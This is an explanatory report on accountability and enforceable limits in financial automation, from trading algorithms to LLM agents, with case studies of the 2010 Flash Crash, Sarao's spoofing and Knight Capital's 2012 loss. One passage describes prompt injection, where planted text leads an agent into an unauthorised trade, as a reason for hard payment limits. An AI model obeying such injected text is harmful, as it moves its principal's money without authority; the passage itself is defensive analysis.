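# Financial automation from algorithmic trading to AI agents: who is accountable, and which limits can be enforced

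## Four kinds of financial automation, and what accountability and constraint mean

Financial automation is the use of computer programs for trading, lending and payment work that people once did by hand. It has four main kinds, which appeared roughly in the following order and are all still in use. In algorithmic trading, a program sends orders to a market. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets when its coded conditions are met. Bots in decentralised finance watch blockchains for profitable opportunities. Agents built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) choose actions and carry them out through software tools. When any of these moves money it should not have, someone has to establish who acted, who pays, and whether any limit could have stopped it.

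### From orders to agents

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, at a stated price or at whatever price the market offers. In algorithmic trading, a program follows a firm's rules to decide when and where to send orders and how large to make them, which lets the firm trade faster. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that such a program usually sits inside one institution and serves one strategy. The institution runs its own risk controls, and brokers, exchanges or clearing members (firms that guarantee the settlement of trades) stand between it and the other party to the trade.

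A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and update by the same rules. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models it as a machine with no discretion, in which a valid transaction changes the current record in exactly one way and an invalid transaction changes nothing. In practice, an ordinary account belongs to whoever holds its private key, a secret number used to sign each transaction. The holder can transact without going through a clerk who might ask questions.

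A smart contract is stored on such a ledger. A lending contract might hold a borrower's collateral, release it when the loan is repaid, and allow the collateral to be sold if its value drops below a threshold. The contract cannot directly access prices outside the blockchain, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. Decentralised finance (DeFi) means lending, exchange and other services that run on smart contracts on public blockchains.

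These contracts run only when they receive a transaction. The transaction that triggers the sale of the collateral usually comes from a bot, a program that repeats a task unattended. DeFi bots look for arbitrage (buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive), loans to liquidate, or portfolios to rebalance. Their owners run them for profit and can switch them off.

A developer turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a payment interface or a trading account, and running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation and produces a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then produces the next request. The person or firm the agent acts for is its principal. The agent's mandate is the authority the principal grants it, including what it may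 do, up to what amount, with whom and for how long.

Definitions of a financial agent differ. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research, reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for LLM software that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges or other agents. This excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and assistants that wait for a person to confirm. Gong's test is whether the software has the power to start or shape a transaction under delegated authority. A simple script with control of a wallet may then count, while a very independent customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. Gong's definition is more useful for accountability, because the money has left the account whether a ten-line script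 or a language model sent it. The *SoK* definition is better for studying how the program came to make the payment.

| Kind of automation | What it supplied | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | Speed | Choosing the strategy, setting limits, stopping the program |
| Smart contract | Execution fixed by code | Getting the code right, supplying outside data, dealing with results that nobody foresaw |
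| DeFi bot | Continuous monitoring | Funding the bot, and keeping it running when markets are under strain |
| LLM agent | Flexibility | Stating the goal and the mandate, granting access to money, answering for the result |

The four kinds can also be combined. An LLM agent might pass an order to a broker's execution algorithm, or compete with bots to exchange tokens through a smart contract that takes its price from an oracle. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that Mao and colleagues describe, connects a language model to blockchain transactions through plugins, and the model either controls the private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. Gong expects experiments of this sort to come first in DeFi, because in regulated finance somebody must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks and settle who is liable before an agent can trade. A DeFi wallet requires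 none of these steps, which makes experiments easier but not safer.

### Stages of trust and levels of autonomy

Gong sorts the same history by the trust problem each stage leaves. Institutional automation covers trading algorithms, automated investment advice and surveillance models inside regulated firms. It leaves the risks that the model is wrong and that the firm oversees it badly. Blockchain automation, which in Gong's scheme includes both smart contracts and DeFi bots, leaves open whether the code is correct, the oracles are trustworthy and the keys are secure. In the third stage, language models explain transactions or look for flaws in contracts, while people or scripts still control execution. The problems are false output, poor data and people who rely on both. In the fourth stage, agents find services, pay for them and sign transactions themselves. The open questions are identity,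 authorisation, accountability and what Gong calls bounded autonomy, which means letting an agent do as much as its principal can safely delegate, and no more.

The boundaries are partly a matter of taste. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) counted three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance), distinguished mainly by how much of the work the software covers and only secondarily by how sophisticated the model is. Under either count, the old trust problems remain when new ones arise. For example, an agent that signs transactions with a smart contract is exposed to every bug in that contract.

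How much an agent may do alone is a separate matter from what it is made of. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent executes types of transaction that people have approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically.
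- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent runs a portfolio or an operation, people set only broad goals and constraints, and nobody oversees single transactions.

The same model could be used at Level 0 in one firm and Level 3 in another. From Level 2 upwards, a person normally sees a bad payment only after it has gone out, so any control that stops it earlier has to be software.

Regulated finance is still near the bottom of this scale, at least in Britain. The newest official figures come from the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2%, about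 two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

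These figures are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part. They also concern only AI. Conventional trading algorithms send orders without a person approving each one, so a low figure for autonomous agents does not mean that a person approves every trade.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The 2026 figure is 86%, though the mix of respondents changed. In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. These were among the 55% of use cases that had some degree of automated decision-making, according to Gong's summary of the survey. The 2% in the 2026 survey is a share of firms rather than use cases, so the two figures cannot show whether autonomy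 has grown.

Supervisors expect the use of AI agents in finance to grow. In her 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, foresaw agents that would transact for consumers and merchants, and others that would devise and execute trading strategies.

### The four parts of accountability

Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to reorder milk on the dairy's website, and 400 litres arrive instead of 40. Accountability for the mistake has four parts.

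Attribution is who acted, and here the dairy's records show that the order came from the assistant's login. Explanation is why it happened, which could be a slip of the finger, a misread note, or a website that counts in crates. Liability is who pays. The owner may owe the dairy the full price whatever the reason, and may or may not be able to recover it from the assistant. Remedy is how the harm is undone. If the owner rings the same morning, the dairy can take the surplus back, but by the end of the week the milk is sour and the only remedy left is money.

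Establishing one part of accountability does not establish the others. On a public blockchain, anyone can see which address sent the funds, but the record may not reveal who holds the key, so attribution is incomplete. A language model will give a fluent reason for a purchase when asked, but that reason may have little to do with what led to the purchase. Remedy is hard wherever settlement is final. Mao and colleagues list irreversible transactions among the features of finance that general research on LLM security tends to neglect.

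The FCA and three other British authorities said in a joint statement of 30 October 2026, summarised by Legal 500, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Regulators will therefore turn to that organisation first, but the statement does not settle how a loss would be divided between it, the model's developer, other suppliers and a customer who gave a careless instruction. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors financial stability, was still asking for clarity about liability for fraud or error, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*.

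### Instructions and enforceable constraints

The café owner could tell the assistant never to spend more than £100 on an order. That instruction works if the assistant remembers it, understands it and means to follow it. The owner could instead give him a payment card that the bank declines above £100, so that he can't exceed the limit with that card even if he misunderstands the instruction. The card limit is an enforceable constraint because it blocks the forbidden action regardless of what the person or program using the card decides.

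The difference between an instruction to the model and a limit in the payment system matters more for LLM agents than for assistants. A language model receives instructions as text, the same form as the emails, web pages and product descriptions it processes. An attacker can plant a sentence in one of these that the model treats as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection. Mao and colleagues use an injected prompt that triggers an unauthorised trade to show how a fault in the model can cause a financial loss. A limit in the payment system applies to the amount and the payee, so text on a web page cannot change it.

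It also matters when a check happens. The bank can refuse a payment before the money leaves, while the owner reads the monthly statement afterward. In markets, a check on an order before it reaches the exchange is called a pre-trade control. Later checks help with attribution and explanation, but they cannot prevent the act, and they lead to a remedy only if somebody can still reverse it or compensate for it. A kill switch falls between the two because it stops a system from sending anything further but does not affect orders that have already gone through.

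The most familiar way to check automated actions beforehand is to have a person approve each one. Breeden says relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be ...", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank is considering whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or halt trading market-wide.

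There is also the question of what a limit counts. A ceiling of £100 per order does not stop ten orders of £100. To stop those, the owner needs a ceiling on the running total, say £300 a week. If *x* is the proposed payment and *y* is what has already gone out this week, the two rules are:

- limit on one action: allow the payment if *x* ≤ 100
- limit on the running total: allow the payment if *x* + *y* ≤ 300

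With both rules in force, three orders of £100 go through and the fourth fails. The first rule can be checked from the payment alone, but the second also requires a record of earlier payments. In Xia and colleagues' formal model, a permission rule takes three inputs (the agent, the transaction and the current state of the ledger) and returns "allow" or "deny". They include the state so that the rule can cover spending limits, temporary keys and authority that lapses after a set time.

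That memory tends to be the weak point of such limits. Somebody has to keep the count where the agent cannot reset it, and the count has to cover every route by which money can leave. For example, two cards with separate weekly limits of £300 allow £600 of spending a week. The standard cautionary example from the older kind of automation is Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading program ran without a working limit in 2012.

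Even a perfect constraint blocks only what someone has managed to write down. In the model of Xia and colleagues, a separate step translates a wish in ordinary language into conditions that the ledger must satisfy once the transactions have run. A program called a solver then searches for transactions meant to satisfy those conditions. "Get milk for the week at a sensible price" might become an order from an approved dairy for at most 60 litres and at most £100. An order for 60 litres of the wrong milk could meet all three conditions. Signed payment mandates, which record what a principal authorised an agent to buy, are an attempt to specify the wish itself.

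### Does each generation become harder to verify?

Xia and colleagues claim that each generation of blockchain automation gains expressiveness, the range of tasks a system can take on, and loses verifiability, the possibility of showing that it does what its specification requires. The early scripts followed fixed rules and did little, but they could be fully verified. Systems with machine learning came next, with people still in the loop, followed by LLM agents that plan and execute several steps by themselves. Xia and colleagues argue that a rule-based bot can be proved correct against its specification, whereas a language model with 13 billion parameters cannot, at least with current proof systems.

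Practitioners report something similar. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said they could not sustain their usual way of validating models as generative and agentic systems spread, because models were becoming too complex for them to understand how inputs map to outputs. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, so this is weaker evidence than a technical result.

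The claim needs qualifying, though. Xia and colleagues say that the literature on smart-contract security documents the pattern most clearly, and stock trading has a different history. Proving that a program meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification is right, so a contract can do exactly what its code prescribes and still send the money to the wrong person. Simple programs that are each easy to check alone may behave in ways that nobody checked when they trade with one another. Finally, the claim is about the program that chooses the action, not the rule that caps its spending. That rule can be a few lines long, and it is just as easy to check when a language model proposes the payment.

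## The Flash Crash of 2010: many algorithms and no single culprit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about twenty minutes. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months working out why. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) attributes the crash to the way ordinary programs reacted to one another, an explanation that does not depend on any program having malfunctioned.

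### Order books, execution algorithms and speed

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 for each point of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. With the index around 1,100, one contract was worth about $55,000. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis instead of the shares.

The E-mini trades on a single electronic platform, whose order book lists the bids to buy and offers to sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the best bids are for 100 contracts at 1,100.00, 150 at 1,099.75 and 400 at 1,099.50. Someone who sells 300 contracts at whatever price is available uses up the first two bids and 50 contracts of the third, lowering the price by half a point. A market is liquid when only a large order can move the price this much. Orders at better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price the earliest trades first,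 which gives faster traders an advantage.

An execution algorithm is a program that carries out a large trade somebody has already decided on. It cuts the trade into small orders and spreads them over time so that they don't exhaust the bids all at once. It can take price, time and trading volume into account, and the customer chooses which. High-frequency traders instead use programs to buy and sell for their own account many times a day, holding little at any moment.

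Automation did make trading cheaper, at least in large stocks. The evidence comes from a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange started publishing its best prices automatically instead of having clerks do it by hand. It began with six large stocks in January, added about 200 over the next two months and brought in the rest at the end of May. Faster quotes help programs much more than people, so Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld could use the staggered dates to separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other changes in the market. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), they found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between the best bid and the best offer in large stocks but had no clear benefit in small ones. However, they studied an ordinary period, and liquidity matters most when markets are behaving unusually.

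### The afternoon of 6 May

Markets were nervous before the crash because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, outstanding bids for the E-mini had fallen to $2.65 billion from nearly $6 billion early that morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the staff's summary and a New York Times article, identifies it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Barclays Capital had supplied the execution algorithm, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

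Those settings made the algorithm sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier programme of at least the same size, the firm had combined manual trading with algorithms based on price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with twenty minutes this time.

A rule like this assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. In a hypothetical example where that is false, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If the algorithm sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + *kS*, and in the next minute it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + *kS*).

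| Illustrative value of *k* | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | Levels off at about 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | Levels off at about 1,636 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | Keeps rising |

The number of lasting buyers could be the same in all three rows. The algorithm's own sales add to volume, and it sells more as volume rises. Once *k* exceeds about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), each minute's sales lead to larger sales in the next. A ceiling of 1,500 contracts a minute or an instruction to stop after a given fall in price would break this loop.

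According to the CFTC and SEC staff, high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts the fund sold early on, then sold about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their holdings. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Bids in the order book fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

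At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. The algorithm still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them as the price recovered, following the same rule it had used during the worst of the fall and finishing at about 2:51.

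The fall spread to individual stocks as arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data. Each pause was prudent for the firm that set it, but it stopped only that firm's trading, so other traders' sell orders kept arriving with fewer bids to meet them. The pause in the E-mini worked better because it stopped all trading in the contract at once and gave buyers time to return.

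Some sell orders had no real bids to match and executed against stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market to meet a duty to quote both sides. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. That evening the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel those trades. Sales at half the earlier price stood because they did not reach the 60% threshold.

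### What the high-frequency traders did

The fullest evidence on the high-frequency traders comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had a record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which identified the buying and selling accounts, more than 15,000 in all. They looked for accounts that traded heavily in the three days before the crash but never held a large position, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. Because they used only earlier trading to sort the accounts, the crash itself could not affect the grouping.

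The 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day. Their combined holdings never passed roughly 4,000 contracts, and those of the Market Makers never passed 1,500, so neither group was going to absorb 75,000. In the minutes before the low, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Traders willing to hold larger positions bought most of the difference, and they were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

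Kirilenko and colleagues measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, and tested whether the relationship changed during the crash. Market Makers usually bought as the price fell, but this pattern changed during the crash. High Frequency Traders usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they kept doing so during the crash. On normal days, the price tended to rise in the second after High Frequency Traders bought, which fits the theory that some of the profit from speed comes from trading against slower traders' out-of-date quotes.

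High-frequency traders could have worsened the crash without changing how they traded, because selling that does little harm in a small dip can deepen a collapse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier draft of the same paper, concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The abstract of the published version no longer includes that conclusion. The regulators' report also relied partly on a preliminary version of this research, whose authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

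### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied causing the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement in which the firm said that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that it believed some 250 firms were trading E-minis during the sell-off. But the share of daily volume is a poor measure, because much of that volume came from traders reselling the same contracts. It is better to compare the firm's sales with those of other investors who were reducing their exposure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, this whole group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, of which Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000. That is a large share for one seller, but other investors accounted for more than half.

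Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund's sale was not the cause. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders designed to execute immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later examined the fund's trades and found that about half its sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 share fund may have broken down. If so, the crash happened partly because buyers who would normally have come from the stock market were missing.

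CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day the report came out, that "there was no one culprit". That still seems right. The sale, the thin book, the fast traders' habits and the firms' separate pauses each contributed, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to see how much it mattered.

### Navinder Sarao

Regulators never brought a case against Waddell & Reed over the sale. Selling many futures quickly and clumsily is not an offence. The only person to face criminal charges over the crash was Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. British police arrested him in April 2015 at the request of the United States.

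American prosecutors and the CFTC accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Other traders on the E-mini's platform can see the quantities on offer near the current price, but not who is offering them. Sarao's program placed large sell orders slightly above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so they stayed visible and rarely traded. These orders made it look as if much more selling was to come. On 6 May he ran the program for over two hours and switched it off at about 2:40 p.m.

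He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to give up about $12.9 million in profits. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already served, four months in a British prison, followed by a year of home confinement.

The plea established that he had deceived other traders over several years, but not that he caused the crash, which no court had to decide. His false orders may well have helped thin out the bids that afternoon. But he had used the same technique on many other days when nothing comparable followed, and he stopped before the steepest part of the fall. Investigators missed him in 2010, when an analyst in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* said there had been no market manipulation.

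### Price bands and trading pauses

The remedies that followed apply to the whole market, whereas the controls that failed at Knight Capital two years later covered only one broker's orders. In June 2010 the SEC and FINRA began a trial of automatic pauses in individual stocks. Price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. For most large stocks the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and for most others it is 10%, with wider bands for very cheap shares and at certain times of day. An exchange may not execute a trade outside the band. If the best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts all stocks when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

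The bands are strictly enforceable because the exchange won't carry out a program's order to sell at a penny, whatever the reason for the order. They would have prevented most of the trades that the exchanges had to cancel in 2010, but not the fall in the E-mini, which stayed under 6% during its worst minutes. A stock can also still lose a great deal in steps small enough to stay inside a moving band.

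### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2010 no single record covered orders across the American stock exchanges, so investigators had to assemble one from sources with different formats. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to track each stock and options order from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) dates full implementation to July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. By then the system was taking in about 154 trillion events a year, compared with the 14.6 trillion forecast in the 2016 plan. Running costs were originally estimated at $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

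Who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail is still in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding scheme as arbitrary but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the database's cost for each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body and the brokers on the two sides, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Citadel Securities and a brokers' association were back in the same court in 2026 with a new petition, and SIFMA, a larger industry body, asked to support them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

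On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the consolidated audit trail from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers would report much the same information as they do now. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* notes that existing reporting continues while the proposal is pending, and that brokers and their customers would probably still bear the cost through transaction fees. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that any change was unlikely before late 2027.

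The database has become less useful for attribution. To protect privacy, the SEC has let its operators remove customers' names and addresses, so investigators must use an older system of requests to brokers to find out who was behind an order. A cost-cutting amendment in March 2026 also allows the deletion of all data older than three years (SEC, 2026). Sarao was arrested almost five years after the crash, which is longer than that limit, though his trades would not have been in this database anyway, because it covers stocks and options, and the E-mini is a future.

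### Do traders built on the same AI model act alike?

In 2010, firms' trading programs had been written separately, but many still withdrew from the market at the same moment because the fall in price triggered similar safeguards. LLM agents could have more in common than those programs did. If hundreds of firms build on a handful of models, their agents may interpret the same news in the same way and all try to sell. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of such correlated positions in April 2025.

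Experimental evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models in a trading game that economists had earlier run with people. Each player gets a private, imperfect hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier players did, and then trades or passes. A player who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The models relied on their own hints more than people had, and so herded less. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, however, the models could be made to herd when copying was the rational choice.

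That is reassuring about agents copying one another, but they could still sell together without doing so. Each player in the game gets a separate hint, whereas agents that run on the same model and read the same headline may in effect get the same hint.

An agent's trades depend on its instructions as well as its model. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira put agents built on language models into a simulated stock market and told some to act as value investors, others to follow trends and others to make markets. The agents kept to their roles, so agents running the same model can take opposite sides of a trade. Whether they do in practice depends on how much their principals' instructions differ, which neither experiment measured in a real market.

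## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading program without a working limit

Market-wide pauses and price bands protect a market from extreme prices, but they do little for a firm whose own program is trading the wrong quantities at fairly ordinary prices. On 1 August 2012, such a fault cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $460 million. The details come from the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

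### How 212 orders became over four million trades

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems, a router named SMARS, took orders from elsewhere in the firm (parent orders) and sent them to exchanges in smaller pieces (child orders). If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send an order for 600 to one exchange and an order for 400 to another. It had to stop once the parent order was filled, which required a running count of the shares bought.

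Until 2003, Knight used a function in the router called Power Peg, and a counter stopped it once the parent order was full. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, and the fault did no harm while Power Peg stayed off.

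The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code. The same flag now had two meanings, depending on which server an order reached.

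The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router began to process orders for pre-market trading. By the market open at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per customer order.

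Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

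Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but it was in an account that collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but incoming orders still carried the reused flag and now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

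### The $2 million limit

The shares collected in the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit on its gross position, counting long and short positions together. The final gross position of about $6.65 billion was more than 3,300 times the limit. If it had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

The $2 million limit did not stop any orders because Knight had not connected it to the system that sent them. Enforcing it depended on people watching a screen. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

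A limit that works has to be checked before each order goes out, and it has to count orders that are still waiting to trade. If *p* is the value of the positions already held, *o* the value of orders sent but not yet executed, *x* the value of the next order and *L* the limit, the rule is:

- allow the order if *p* + *o* + *x* ≤ *L*

Suppose the limit is $2 million, and the firm holds $1.5 million in positions and has $400,000 of outstanding orders. A new order for $200,000 fails because it would bring the total to $2.1 million, although the positions alone would leave room for it. If the check didn't count outstanding orders (*o*), a fast program could send orders far over the limit before the first trades were reported back. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they didn't count outstanding orders.

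Stopping the router at $2 million might have interrupted normal business, since the account held positions from several sources, but a much looser limit would still have helped. At the same steady rate, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million. Knight also had the technology to enforce limits automatically, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when they reached a limit on profit and loss.

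Knight limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if it had covered them, a price limit does not catch an order whose price is right but whose quantity is wrong.

| Missing control | When it would have acted | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
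| Retest of Power Peg after the counter moved | 2005 | Shown that Power Peg no longer stopped |
| Check of the installation by a second technician | Late July 2012 | Found the server with the old code |
| Error e-mails built into system monitoring | From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August | Given staff almost 90 minutes before the opening to find the fault |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | At the first surplus child order | Blocked the surplus |
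| Firm-wide capital limit connected to order entry | Seconds or minutes later, depending on the limit | Capped the position, whatever the cause |
| Written rule for disconnecting a faulty system | Once staff saw the position, soon after 9:30 a.m. | Stopped new orders, but left Knight with the shares already traded |

The retest and the second technician would have caught only this mistake, while the comparison in the router and the capital limit would also have worked against faults that nobody at Knight had thought of. Knight had already had a warning about this difference in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but according to the SEC it did not broadly consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

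### SEC Rule 15c3-5

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. As the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains, Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The text of the rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), has four main requirements:

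- **Checks before the order leaves.** The broker's system must reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- **Capital thresholds.** The system must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- **Control by the broker.** The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer in a hurry cannot turn them off. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits, and it keeps overall responsibility.
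- **Certification.** The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

Knight was in breach from July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the accident, because its controls were already inadequate. The SEC had to show only that Knight had access to the market and lacked adequate controls. It did not have to establish any intent behind the router's purchases of millions of shares, whereas prosecutors in the Sarao case had to deal with what he intended when he placed his orders. The SEC called Knight's violations wilful, which in this branch of law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know that it was breaking a rule.

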